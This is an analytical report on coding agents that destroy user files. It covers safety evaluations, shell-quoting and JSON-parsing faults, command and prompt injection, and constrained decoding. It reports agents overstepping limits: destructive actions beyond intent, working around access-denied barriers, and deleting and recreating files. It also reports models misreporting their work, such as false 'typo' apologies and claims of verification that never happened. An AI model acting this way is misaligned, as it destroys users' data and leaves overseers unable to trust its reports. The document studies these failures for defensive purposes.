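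An agent that never touches a file would get a perfect avoidance score, so the combined measure is more informative. It requires the model to finish a difficult task correctly and leave the user's data alone. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44 on the combined measure.

Results also vary greatly with the task. In a harder OpenAI test, the agent has to undo its own changes after a long job and keep the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.57. On the original evaluation, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, so that score can't mean that a model is safe with other people's files 88% of the time.

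Both tests mainly measure whether an agent can tell its own work from the user's and leave the user's alone. That skill is valuable and relevant to both mistakes and overreach. But it has little to do with handling spaces, tildes or backslashes, so an agent with a perfect score could still write `rm -rf maps cache`.

A test in the GPT-6 report comes closer to Ana's situation. OpenAI put models into simulated office software with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and resources that looked alike, always leaving a safe way to finish the task. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. With OpenAI's usual policy on when to ask for confirmation, neither model took any. But the models were using email, browsers and sales tools, so the result may not carry over to a shell.

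In another test, the models ran into a barrier, such as an access-denied message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, but the pattern resembles the virtual machine case, where the model met an obstacle and kept going.

### How far to trust an agent's explanation

The target test depends on what the agent meant, and often the only evidence of that is the agent's own account. After deleting the Windows profile folder, Claude Opus 5 apologised for a "typo", although it had typed the path correctly. Antigravity's agent diagnosed a path parsing error from its own logs, and Gemini CLI concluded that a command had "likely failed silently".

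When a model explains an earlier command, it has little evidence beyond the conversation, which the user can also read. It may also be trying to placate an upset user, and "typo" is a word people tend to use when they apologise.

Models also misreport their work when nothing has gone wrong yet. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol writing in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, when the model knew that it had not. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to tempt models into such claims, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. These results are a reason to check an agent's account against other evidence, although neither is about apologies after an accident.

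An agent's reasoning before a command is better evidence of its intention than an apology afterwards. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which made destructive behaviour easier to detect. This may not last, because OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information. Users' posts about accidents also seldom include the agent's reasoning.

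The most dependable evidence is the exact command, the shell, and the folder it ran in. Anyone can run a harmless command containing `\"` in PowerShell and see where the string ends, without trusting the agent or the user. This helps with the reading test and often with the structured-tool test. Relying on this evidence also skews the record toward quoting faults, because they leave visible proof in the log and a mistaken belief may leave none.

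Outsiders have confused different kinds of failure. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated rationale, attributes the data loss to "misalignment in interpreting user instructions and permissions". The Decoder linked the deleted home directories to the system card's description of a model that takes destructive alternatives instead of asking. But if Thibault Sottiaux's account is right, the model never meant to delete the user's files. Training a model to ask before it substitutes one machine for another would not necessarily stop it from getting `HOME` wrong.

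Nobody has published a rate of destructive errors per command for any agent. OpenAI's "handful" of home directory deletions could be out of millions of commands or billions. Without that rate, we can't tell whether agents do worse in PowerShell than in bash, or worse than people. Users also post more readily about losing a whole drive than about a missing folder they could restore, so the known accidents don't represent the ordinary ones well.

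### The user, the model or the interface

An agent's access limits how much it can destroy, but doesn't explain why it destroyed a particular folder. Some people blame these accidents on users who gave an agent too much access, and the home directory deletions support that view, because most of those users had turned off the protections. OpenAI explains that Codex restricts file edits to the current workspace by default, which would probably have saved the home directories but not Ana's maps, which were inside the project. According to The Decoder, OpenAI accepted that the home directory deletions should not happen even in the unprotected mode.

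More care may prevent some of these accidents, but experienced programmers have made the same slips with spaces and tildes, and even a very low error rate produces accidents when agents run enough commands. Others still blame a careless model. They argue that the rules for quoting are public and current models know them, so a more careful model would apply them every time. The rise in avoidance scores from 0.66 to 0.90 suggests that training can make agents more careful, at least with a user's edits. Testing an unproven deletion script on a real home directory is also clearly careless.

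Unrelated programmers and agents keep making the same errors, which is evidence against the interface. Apple's developers in 2001, the developer of the Bumblebee installer in 2011 and coding agents today have little in common except the shell. This argument can go too far, because someone can always imagine an interface that would have prevented a given accident. The virtual machine case shows the limit of this argument, since no general-purpose tool would have known that the user meant only machines 1, 2 and 3.

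These views are compatible. If the shell did supply the old value of `HOME`, the accident required wide access, a model that reused a dangerous variable name, and a shell that expanded the variable before its new value took effect. Removing any one would probably have saved the files. In the table below, "interface fault" therefore means that a better interface would have prevented the loss, even if others also made mistakes.

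The table leaves out two accidents, Cursor's deletion of a home directory and the loss of 700 GB under GPT-5.4, because too little is known about what the agent was trying to delete or what it ran. "Doubtful" means that the evidence allows more than one answer.

| Accident | Unintended target? | Two readings? | Structured tool would help? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2025: folder named `~` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interface fault |
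| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026: drive F | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interface fault |
| Codex on Windows: folder `qa,comma` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interface fault, though the exact target is uncertain |
| Claude Code, September 2026: 614 junctions | Yes | No | Yes | Context dependence, perhaps with faulty deletion code |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026: home directories | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Interface fault if the shell supplied the old value, plain error if the model wrote the wrong path |
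| Claude Opus 5, August 2026: profile folder | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Mistaken identity, perhaps because of two path notations |
| Claude Code, December 2025: stray `~/` | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Antigravity, late 2025: drive D | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unknown, since the cause of the short path is unclear |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025: missing folder | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unknown, since the overwriting theory is weak |
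| Claude Opus 4.8, August 2026: safe-delete script | Yes | No | No | Plain error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026: virtual machines | No | No | No | Overreach |

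## Command injection: the same fault with a hostile author

The causes of five of these eleven accidents are uncertain, mostly because nobody had to investigate them. A lost folder hurts one user, who may only post about it. If the same kind of misreading lets a stranger run commands on other people's computers, it is a security flaw. The software's maker then usually publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and the fix, and public catalogues assign the flaw a number. These advisories and catalogues are therefore by far the longest record of programs misreading commands.

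Much of that record concerns command injection, in which text supplied as data runs as part of a command.

### A surname in a database query

The best-studied kind of injection involves SQL, the language in which programs send queries to databases. Suppose a map library has a search page, and its program builds each query by pasting the name a visitor types between two fixed pieces of text. If the visitor types "Baker", the query is:

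`SELECT title FROM maps WHERE maker = 'Baker'`

The relevant part of the database's grammar looks roughly like this:

```
condition → column "=" string
string    → "'" text "'"
```

A surname with an apostrophe causes trouble:

| What the program sends | How the database reads the name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `'Baker'` | All of it is `text` | The search works |
| `'O'Brien'` | `O` is `text`, and the rest falls outside the string | A syntax error |
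| `'O''Brien'` | All of it is `text`, with two apostrophes standing for one | The search works |

The error on the page in the second row was accidental. An attacker would add text after the apostrophe to make the whole query valid again, and the database would execute the added text as part of the query.

In 2006, Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, gave the first formal definition of such an attack. They treat the program as a function *P* that combines fixed strings with the inputs *i*₁ to *i*ₙ. Each input may first pass through a filter *f*, such as one that doubles apostrophes. The query *q* = *P*(*i*₁, …, *i*ₙ) is an injection if:

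1. *q* has a valid parse tree, and
2. at least one filtered input in *q* is not a complete unit of a permitted kind. In other words, no permitted node of the tree covers exactly that input and nothing else.

The unprotected name O'Brien meets the second condition but not the first, so it counts as an error, not an attack. The programmer decides which units to permit. A search page might allow only text and numbers, but the bug tracker Bugzilla let users save whole search conditions, so it would have to permit those too.

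Su and Wassermann built a tool called SQLCheck that applies the definition while a program runs:

1. It wraps each piece of user input in a pair of random markers.
2. The program builds the query as usual, and the markers travel with the input.
3. A parser reads the marked query by the database's grammar, with added rules that allow a pair of markers only around a complete permitted unit.
4. If the query parses, SQLCheck removes the markers and sends it to the database. Otherwise it blocks the query.

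The tests of SQLCheck covered five web applications, each written in two programming languages. For each language, SQLCheck let through all 3,824 legitimate requests and blocked all 18,424 attacks, taking about three milliseconds per query. Another research group had collected the attacks from published reports, so none had been designed to defeat SQLCheck.

### Structure or finished values

Su and Wassermann proved that their method blocks every injection and nothing else, but the proof depends on their definition of an injection. Six years later, Ray and Ligatti argued in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* that this definition counts some harmless inputs as injections and misses some real ones.

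Su and Wassermann's test, which requires each input to be a complete unit of the command's syntax, can flag harmless input. If a program joins a file name, a dot and an extension into one quoted string, neither input is a complete string, so both fail. The test can also miss harmful input, because a function call may be a single complete unit and still make the database do something harmful. Su and Wassermann let the programmer forbid function calls, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that programmers would know which units to forbid.

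Under one proposed definition, an injection occurs when at least one character of untrusted input ends up as code. A character counts as code unless it is part of a finished value, such as a number or a quoted string, which needs no further evaluation.

The two definitions classify the folder named `~` differently. Suppose a tool pastes the folder's name after `rm -rf`. In the shell's grammar `~` is a single word, so it is not an injection under the parse-tree definition if that definition permits words. But the shell still has to replace the tilde with the path of the home directory, so the tilde is code under Ray and Ligatti's definition. If the tool pastes in `maps cache` instead, the name is an injection under both definitions. It fails the parse-tree definition because no single unit of the grammar covers the whole name, and Ray and Ligatti's because the space acts as a separator outside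 any value.

Both definitions would accept `maps` in place of `maps cache`, because a wrong name can be a perfectly good value.

### From escaping to parameters

Programmers first dealt with SQL injection mainly by escaping, which means changing special characters so that the database treats them as ordinary text. For example, they doubled the apostrophe in O'Brien. Banning apostrophes would also have kept them out of the query, but it would have excluded valid names like O'Brien.

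Escaping has to suit the place where the text will end up. Rules for text inside quotation marks don't protect a number, because it isn't quoted. The program must also escape text every time it builds a query, even when it reuses text it stored earlier. Su and Wassermann point out that escaping alone does not guarantee the structure of the finished query.

A parameterised query keeps the name out of the query text altogether:

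`SELECT title FROM maps WHERE maker = ?`

The program sends `O'Brien` separately from the query. The question mark holds a fixed place in the query where only a value can go, so the apostrophe cannot be read as the end of a string and needs no escaping. Ray and Ligatti give a theoretical reason to prefer this method. They prove that, in their simplified version of SQL, every program that always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its query is open to injection.

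Parameters normally stand only for values, so a program that lets users choose which table to search, or write their own conditions, needs some other check.

Bash parses a line before inserting a variable's value, so the value cannot start a new command. Double quotation marks also keep the value in one piece, so `"$old"` is roughly the shell's version of the question mark.

A program can start another program without a shell. SEI's *ENV33-C*, a rule for C programmers, recommends replacing `system()`, which passes a string to a shell, with `execve()`, which takes a list of separate arguments.

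### When another parser reads the data

Passing data separately from commands prevents injection only if the receiving program doesn't interpret the data as commands. In September 2014, the developer Stéphane Chazelas reported a flaw, soon nicknamed Shellshock, that had been in bash for about 25 years.

The flaw was in a convenience feature that lets bash pass functions, which are small named pieces of shell code, to other copies of itself. Bash passed them through environment variables, which can hold only text. Each new copy read any variable value that looked like a function definition as code. Because of a mistake in this step, it also ran commands that came after the definition.

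Many web servers put parts of a visitor's request into environment variables before starting a script. If the script used bash, any visitor could run commands on the server. The web server had kept the visitor's text separate from any command, as it should, but bash parsed the text anyway. The first repair was incomplete. The lasting one made bash look for functions only in variables with specially marked names and treat the values of all others as plain data.

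Programs also have to distinguish options from other arguments. Suppose Ana's folder contains a file called `-r`, left over from a mistyped command. She runs `rm *` to delete the loose files, expecting the directories to stay. The shell replaces `*` with a list of names that includes `-r`, which `rm` treats as an option, so it deletes the directories too.

Quotation marks around the name would not help, since `rm` would still receive the same two characters. Passing the arguments as a list would not help either, for the same reason. Ana could use `rm -- *`, where the two hyphens mark the end of the options, or `rm ./*`, which puts `./` in front of every name so that none begins with a hyphen. When an attacker chooses the name, security researchers call the fault argument injection.

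On Windows, passing arguments as a list may not keep them separate. The documentation for `Command`, which starts other programs in the Rust programming language, states that each argument is passed unchanged and that no shell evaluates it. But *CVE-2024-24576* (Albini, 2024) explains that Windows gives a new program all its arguments as one string, so Rust has to join the list and the receiving program has to split the string again.

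Most programs split the string by roughly the same rules, but cmd, which also runs batch files (scripts whose names end in `.bat` or `.cmd`), does not. Rust had special escaping rules for batch files, but they missed some cases, so a hostile argument could run as a command. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of security flaws, the same fault affected several programming languages. Microsoft had written as early as 2011 that such arguments were difficult to escape.

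Albini reports that the Rust team found no way to escape every argument correctly for cmd. They improved the escaping rules and made `Command` return an error when it cannot escape an argument safely. As a result, Rust may now reject some valid arguments, according to MITRE's *CVE-2024-24576*. Five months later, the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024) announced that the fix had missed some batch files, because the test for recognising them treated file names slightly differently from Windows. Rust 1.81.0 corrected this.

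An agent's command can be subject to cmd's parsing rules even if nobody chose to use cmd. On Windows, for example, the package installer npm starts through a batch file, which cmd runs. A harness that passes npm separate arguments therefore still depends on how cmd parses them.

### Official advice and the tool servers that followed

In July 2024, after attackers had used command injection flaws to break into network equipment, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a *Secure by Design Alert* (CISA, 2024). The agencies wrote that developers had long been able to prevent such flaws by separating user input from the command. They put the responsibility on software makers, including their executives, rather than on the customers who install the patches.

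The alert's main example is a Python program that creates a folder with a name supplied by a user. CISA prefers a built-in function to any command, and a list of arguments to a string. With the name `maps cache`, in an empty folder, the options work out like this:

| Python code | What it creates | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `os.system("mkdir " + name)` | Two folders, `maps` and `cache` | The shell can read any part of the name as code |
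| `subprocess.run(["mkdir", name])` | One folder, `maps cache` | `mkdir` can read a name that begins with a hyphen as an option |
| `os.mkdir(name)` | One folder, `maps cache` | The name can be a path to somewhere else |

CISA suggests automatic rules that reject code of the first kind before it enters a project. In a footnote about the last row, it warns developers to make sure that the argument to `os.mkdir()` doesn't lead outside the intended folder. In October 2024, CISA and the FBI also listed putting user input in command strings as a bad practice for software makers.

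Developers soon wrote a lot of new code of this kind. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. A developer writes a tool server, a program that offers tools to the agent, and the model fills in the arguments. Command-line programs already did the work of many tools, so the easiest way to build a server was to paste the model's arguments into a command.

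Four of the resulting flaws, with their repairs:

| Tool server | What it controls | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-server-kubernetes, July 2025 | Kubernetes, which runs software on groups of machines | Put arguments into a shell command | Version 2.5.0 |
| mcp-server-git, December 2025 | Git | Let Git read a value as an option | Rejects values that begin with a hyphen, and checks that the rest name something in the project's history |
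| godot-mcp, February 2026 | The Godot game engine | Put the project's path into a shell command | Starts the program directly, without a shell |
| sf-mcp-server, February 2026 | Salesforce customer records | Built a shell command from user input | Version 1.0.3 |

MITRE's *CVE-2025-53355* is the official record of the first flaw. The person who reported it recommended passing the arguments as a separate list, according to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53355* (2025). The godot-mcp developers did this by changing one call from `exec()` to `execFile()`, according to GitHub's *godot-mcp has Command Injection via unsanitized projectPath* (2026). Lutra Security's *sf-mcp-server has a Command Injection in query_records tool* (2026) reports that the Salesforce server also used `exec()`.

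Passing arguments as a list would not have been enough to protect the Git server. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) explains that a value that looked like an option could make Git overwrite a file. The fix rejects values that begin with a hyphen, which blocks almost no legitimate input because Git does not allow branch names to start with one. A second check, that the value names something already in the repository, also catches a model's accidental misspellings.

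OSV's *PYSEC-2026-409* (2026) reports that command injection was possible even in the read-only mode of another Kubernetes server, the similarly named mcp-kubernetes-server. A filter that parses a command differently from the shell can misclassify it, a general risk that Momot and colleagues also describe for web application firewalls.

An honest user could trigger some of the same faults that these advisories warn attackers could exploit. Suppose a game developer keeps a project in a folder called `Prices in $US`. If a tool server pastes that path into a Unix shell command, even inside double quotation marks, the shell treats `$US` as a variable. Since no variable called `US` is set, the path becomes `Prices in `. If the server uses `execFile()` instead, the dollar sign is an ordinary character.

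An attacker without direct access to a tool server can also put instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A model that follows them may copy a hostile value into an argument. This is prompt injection, and there is no equivalent of the parameterised query to prevent it. A database can parse a query before it receives the name, but a language model reads the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, with no grammar to mark where the instructions end.

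### Which defences work without an attacker?

The bug in Apple's 2001 iTunes installer closely resembles a command injection, except that there was no attacker. Apple's developer wrote a delete command that included the name of the user's disk, and a space in that name changed which folders the command would delete. The bug doesn't fit the formal definition exactly, because the shell splits a variable's value after it has built the parse tree. But quotation marks around the variable would have kept the name in one piece whether or not anyone meant harm.

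Tool servers divide the work in the same way. A developer writes the command and a model supplies a value, so the defences against injection apply almost unchanged.

An agent with a full shell is a harder case. Su and Wassermann assume that the fixed parts of a query express what the programmer intended, so they do not count it as an injection when a programmer mistakenly writes a query that deletes a needed table. Ana's agent wrote all of `rm -rf maps cache`, so the command cannot be divided into fixed and supplied parts. The model meant `maps cache` as a single argument, but the harness had no way of checking the command against that intention.

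Sassaman and colleagues divide the defences against injection into several groups. They fare differently when the author of the whole command is honest:

| Defence | Against an attacker | Against an honest slip like Ana's |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping special characters | Fails if the rules miss one case | Works if software adds the quotation marks, but the software must know where the name begins and ends |
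| Tracking text that came from outside | Shows which text to distrust | Little use, since the agent wrote all of it |
| Rejecting text that looks dangerous | Fails if the list misses one case | Would have to reject spaces |
| Passing data separately from commands | Stops data from becoming code | Keeps the name in one piece |
| Comparing the command's structure with approved ones | Blocks unfamiliar structures | Works only if the approved `rm` command takes a single name |

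Passing data separately is the best of these defenses against both accidents and attacks. It works by making the author mark where the name begins and ends. How well the others work depends more on who the author is. Incomplete escaping, for instance, protects much better against accidents than against attacks, because an honest agent may never write the obscure combination of characters that the rules miss. The Rust team rated the gap in its first repair as low severity because triggering it required such unusual conditions.

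When Rust rejects an argument, an honest agent can rename the file or choose another method, while an attacker can use the error to learn what the check blocks. A harness that explains its errors in detail helps both, and after a prompt injection, an honest model may be passing on an attacker's text.

No defence against injection checks whether a value is the right one. Suppose Ana's maps are in a database, and an agent deletes the old ones with a parameterised query:

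`DELETE FROM maps WHERE year < ?`

If the agent supplies 2016 when Ana meant 1916, the database treats the number only as a value, but it still deletes a century of maps. Steam's deletion would have gone wrong in a similar way even without a shell, because an empty string is also a valid value. A program that joined it to a slash would have targeted the root of the file system.

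## Tool-call formats: JSON, patches and code

A parameterised query keeps Ana's year apart from the command, but the agent still has to send both to the harness in a tool call. That call is also text, and another parser has to read it before anything happens to the maps.

### From tokens to a call

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Code Mode*, a 2025 article by Varda and Pai from the network company Cloudflare, explains how software distinguishes a tool call from ordinary prose. Developers train the model to produce a special token with no written form before a call, and another after it. When the model produces the second token, the software pauses the model and parses the text between the two, usually JSON.

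Suppose Ana's harness offers a tool called `delete_item`. The harness describes it to the model in a schema, which gives the tool's name, its purpose and the type of each field. *Notation Matters* (2026) traces this convention to an interface that OpenAI introduced in 2023. If the schema requires a text `path`, the harness can reject a call that has no path or gives a number instead.

Users cannot type the special tokens, so a sentence that only mentions a call doesn't run as one. But *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system of agents for engineering simulations, reports that one family of Qwen models put its calls in the ordinary text of the reply. The system therefore searches the reply for JSON and, if simpler methods fail, takes the first passage in curly brackets. If such a system had a deletion tool, a model that wrote "I shouldn't send `{"path": "maps"}`, because those are the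 originals" might trigger the call it was ruling out.

### The same label twice

Ali and Smith found that duplicate labels are one cause of parser differentials. The JSON standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), says only that labels "SHOULD be unique" and calls the behaviour of software that receives duplicates unpredictable. Many parsers keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return all the values.

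MySQL used to keep the first value when a JSON object contained duplicate keys. Hatlen (2017), in *Bug #86866 Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, asked for it to keep the last instead, and its developers made the change. Douglas Crockford, who devised JSON, had written earlier in *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013) that in a perfect world the rule that keys SHOULD be unique would become a MUST, "but we can't". He suggested that parsers should reject duplicates, and that any parser that didn't must keep the last value. The 2017 JSON standard contains neither rule.

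An honest model might plausibly write a key twice, because it can't erase what it has already written. If it writes `"path": "maps"` and then notices the mistake, it may add `"path": "maps cache"` later in the same call. A parser that keeps the last value deletes the thumbnails, as the model intended, but one that keeps the first deletes Ana's drawings. Rejecting the call would delay the task by a few seconds.

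### Mending broken calls

Bray's standard requires programs that write JSON to follow the grammar strictly, but it lets parsers accept other forms, much as Postel advised. Harness developers have a practical reason to accept those forms, since every rejected call means another round with the model.

*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes such a repair in a harness called Terminus-2. A model had put C code containing `fopen("model.bin", "rb")` inside a JSON string without escaping the quotation marks, so the parser read the first inner mark as the end of the string and rejected the call. The repair finds a quotation mark followed by the next expected label, treats it as the end of the string, and escapes all the marks before it. This guess about what the model meant will usually be right, though the paper gives no success rate. Code containing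 a quotation mark followed by that label could cause the repair to end the string in the wrong place.

*PDE-Agents* also mends JSON that stops too early, by adding the missing brackets. Here is how that could go wrong with files. Models have a limit on the length of their output, and suppose a long reply reaches it in the middle of a deletion:

`{"path": "/home/ana/atlas/maps`

A strict parser rejects a tool call that is cut off partway. A parser that repairs it by adding the missing quotation mark and bracket produces a valid call to delete the drawings, when the model had been about to add ` cache` to the name. Rerunning a simulation that had a wrong parameter is much easier than recovering deleted drawings.

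A default value can also give a call a meaning the model didn't intend. If a `move_item` tool has an `overwrite` field that defaults to true, a call that omits the field will replace an existing file without an error, even if the model meant the move to fail in that case. Making the field required forces the model to choose a value, even when it lacks the information to choose correctly.

### Counting backslashes

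Inside a JSON string, `\n` stands for a line break and `\\` for one backslash. If text passes through *k* parsers that read backslashes this way, the author must write 2ᵏ backslashes for one to remain: two for one parser, four for two, eight for three.

Suppose Ana also has a Windows computer with a folder called `C:\new`, and an agent there sends commands to bash without quotation marks around the path.

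| Written inside the JSON string | After the JSON parser | After bash |
|---|---|---|
| `C:\new` | `C:`, a line break, `ew` | The word `C:`, then a separate command `ew` |
| `C:\\new` | `C:\new` | `C:new` |
| `C:\\\\new` | `C:\\new` | `C:\new` |

In the top row, the path now contains a line break. Windows doesn't allow line breaks in file names, so a tool that passed the path directly to the operating system would get an error. But a shell treats a line break as the end of a command. If an agent using cmd wrote `rmdir /s /q C:\new` with one backslash, the first line would be `rmdir /s /q C:`. Like `d:` without its backslash, `C:` means the drive's current directory, so the command could target whatever folder the agent was working in.

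A strict JSON parser catches an unescaped backslash in a Windows path only when the backslash and the first letter of the folder's name don't form a valid escape sequence. JSON defines `\b`, `\f`, `\n`, `\r` and `\t`, so `C:\backup`, `C:\files`, `C:\new`, `C:\reports` and `C:\temp` all parse without an error but produce the wrong path. The parser rejects `C:\maps` because JSON doesn't define `\m`.

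The value of *k* is also hard to know. Bash leaves backslashes alone in single quotation marks, and so do cmd and PowerShell, so JSON is the only layer. In double quotation marks, bash shortens `\\` to `\` but leaves `\n` unchanged, so two and four backslashes in the JSON both give the right path. If the command contains a short Python program, Python adds another layer and can turn the `\n` in a path into a line break even if the path came through JSON intact. Nested shells add more layers.

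*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how much one unexpected layer of parsing lowers an agent's success rate. It gave models 56 small tasks, such as creating a file whose text is full of quotation marks and backslashes, and checked the results exactly. Running the same commands inside the double quotation marks of a second shell lowered success by 55 to 73 percentage points in all eight model configurations. Pasting the commands into JSON without escaping them lowered it by 52 to 66 points. When software did the escaping correctly, success did not fall in either case. Between 23% and 47% of the failing commands still returned an exit status indicating success.

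The researchers also told the models, in one sentence and without advice, that a second shell would read the command. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate through that shell rose from 30% to 91%. But when the researchers ran these adapted commands directly, only 55% worked, compared with 95% of the model's ordinary commands. The model could escape commands for either situation if it had the right information about which one applied. Two of the eight configurations did not improve when given the extra sentence.

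These tasks are deliberately awkward and cover only bash, so the figures don't show how often everyday commands break. But harnesses do handle commands differently, and a backslash that is correct in one can be wrong in another. In a survey of six agent systems, Li and colleagues found that Codex passes the model's command to a shell as a string, OpenHands splits it into arguments and starts the program without a shell, and AutoGen writes the model's code to a temporary file.

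### Constrained decoding

A developer can also stop the model from writing malformed calls in the first place. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of a token to zero if that token could not continue a valid output under a chosen grammar. It then scales up the others:

*P′(token) = P(token) / Z*,

where *Z* is the total probability of the tokens the grammar allows. Suppose Ana's agent gives 25% to `{`, which starts a tool call, and 75% to words that would start a question to Ana. If the grammar accepts only tool calls, *Z* is 0.25 and the bracket's probability rises to 100%. The agent makes the call and Ana never sees the question.

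The gain in validity can be large. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tested models that generate tokens in a flexible order instead of from left to right. Sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the likeliest, lowered one model's accuracy on JSON tool calls from 63.9% to 22.3%, largely because many outputs were invalid. The constraint guaranteed that every output was valid and brought accuracy back to nearly 63.9%.

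Several earlier studies had found that forcing a format makes models reason worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compared eleven open models and blame mainly the prompts and formats, which had differed between the conditions. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding generally did as well or better. They also have a short proof. If the right answer has probability *A*, and *Z*₁ to *Z*ₜ are the allowed totals at each token along the way, the constraint changes its probability to

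*A / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)*.

No *Z* is greater than one, so the result can't be smaller than *A* as long as the grammar accepts the right answer. If the grammar rejects it, the probability is zero.

The same division applies to every wrong answer that the grammar accepts. Say that out of 100 deletion calls, 80 would be right, 5 would name the wrong folder and 15 would be malformed. If the constraint splits those 15 between the other two groups in proportion to their size, about 94 calls are right and 6 delete the wrong folder. Accuracy and damage both increase, although retrying the malformed calls might have produced a similar mistake. The risk is greater if the model tends to write malformed calls when it is confused.

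*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) gives evidence that the constraint doesn't improve judgment. Lee gave three small Qwen models requests that none of ten tools could handle, so the right answer was "None". The grammar allowed that answer, but in four of six combinations of model and language, the models were still worse at declining under the constraint than when writing freely, by up to 29.5 percentage points. On requests that did need a tool, the constraint made them better. In 698 cases it turned a failure to decline into a correct "None", but in 545 of these the model had previously given no readable answer. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) had found a similar trade-off. One model chose tools much more accurately, while another became less reliable, probably because it now picked a tool when none was suitable. Larger models may decline more dependably.

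A grammar can even stop a model from using tools. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave models search tools and required the final answer to be JSON. All six open-weight models used the tools in every session without the JSON requirement and in none with it. The researchers traced the failure in the Qwen models to the JSON grammar, which blocked the angle bracket that begins their tool calls. Some models filled the required fields with empty lists, and one wrote "Simulated Web Search Results". An agent under the same constraint could describe a folder it had never listed. Applying the grammar only after the model had finished using its tools solved the problem.

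None of this checks whether a field holds the right value. `/home/ana/atlas/maps` and `/home/ana/atlas/maps cache` are both text, so both satisfy the schema for `delete_item`. In a small trial of typed operations, QuoteBench (Li et al.) found that 11 of 36 programs failed, most often because the model had copied the delimiters around a piece of text in the instructions as if they were part of the text.

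In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a bug in constrained sampling had made the model switch languages mid-sentence, in what the team believed was less than 0.25% of sessions. The investigation also found a model behavior that was riskier for users' files.

### When a patch fails

Codex edits files with a tool called `apply_patch`. A patch gives the lines to remove and the lines to add, along with a few unchanged lines that show where the edit belongs. To correct a spelling in Ana's list of place names, the central part of a patch might be:

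```
 Aarhus
-Oddense
+Odense
 Ribe
```

If the file doesn't contain the lines a patch is meant to replace, the tool can't apply the patch, and the harness prompts the model to try again. The Codex team found some reports of the model deleting the file and recreating it instead. Tibo calls this "correct in the limit", since the file ends up as intended if both steps succeed. If the user interrupts the agent between them, or the second step fails, the file is gone. The team planned to train later models not to do this and, in the meantime, to limit risky sequences of edits. It did not say how often the model did this.

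Between the two steps, the conversation may hold the only copy of any work Ana hasn't saved elsewhere. Codex shortens long conversations by having the model summarise them and start again from the summary. If that happened at this point, the agent would have to rebuild the file from a description of it.

A failed patch can also be the first sign of a conflicting edit. The old line may be missing because Ana has already corrected it. If the agent responds by recreating the file from its earlier copy, it will remove whatever else she changed. The tool's strictness therefore protects her work only if the agent rereads the file after the error.

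### Code instead of JSON

A JSON call usually does one thing, and the model has to read the result before making the next call. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed that models write Python programs instead, an approach called CodeAct. Success rates rose by up to 20 percentage points, and the models needed up to 30% fewer actions.

Varda and Pai revived the idea for tool servers. They argue that models write code better than tool calls because they have read code from millions of real projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. Their method turns a server's tools into functions and gives the model a single tool that runs programs. According to InfoQ (2026), Cloudflare had a server by April 2026 that exposed only two tools, `search()` and `execute()`. Cloudflare sells the platform that runs such code, so independent tests are better evidence here.

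Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared the two formats on 309 tasks. Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of 14 models, but the average went slightly the other way because the remaining three did so badly:

| Model | Accuracy with JSON calls | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
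| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| Average of all 14 | 78.6% | 77.0% |

The three weak performers, including GPT-4.1, all miscounted a layer of escaping and wrote the two characters `\n` where the program needed a line break. This is the reverse of what happened to `C:\new`, and it is harmless because Python refuses to run the program. The functions in this test only returned their own arguments, so the test shows how well models write calls, not what the calls would do to a disk.

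Code has a clearer advantage in long jobs. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) generated practice runs for agents in JSON and Python and discarded the failures. Running out of steps accounted for 25.76% of the JSON failures and 0.02% of the Python failures. An agent that runs out of steps while reorganising files may leave only some of them moved.

Python would also have prevented the loss of Ana's maps. The equivalent of her agent's command, `shutil.rmtree(maps cache)`, is a syntax error because the name isn't in quotation marks. Python checks the syntax of the whole program before running any of it, so it wouldn't have deleted anything. A program can also pass a file name straight from a directory listing to a function, so the model doesn't have to copy it out.

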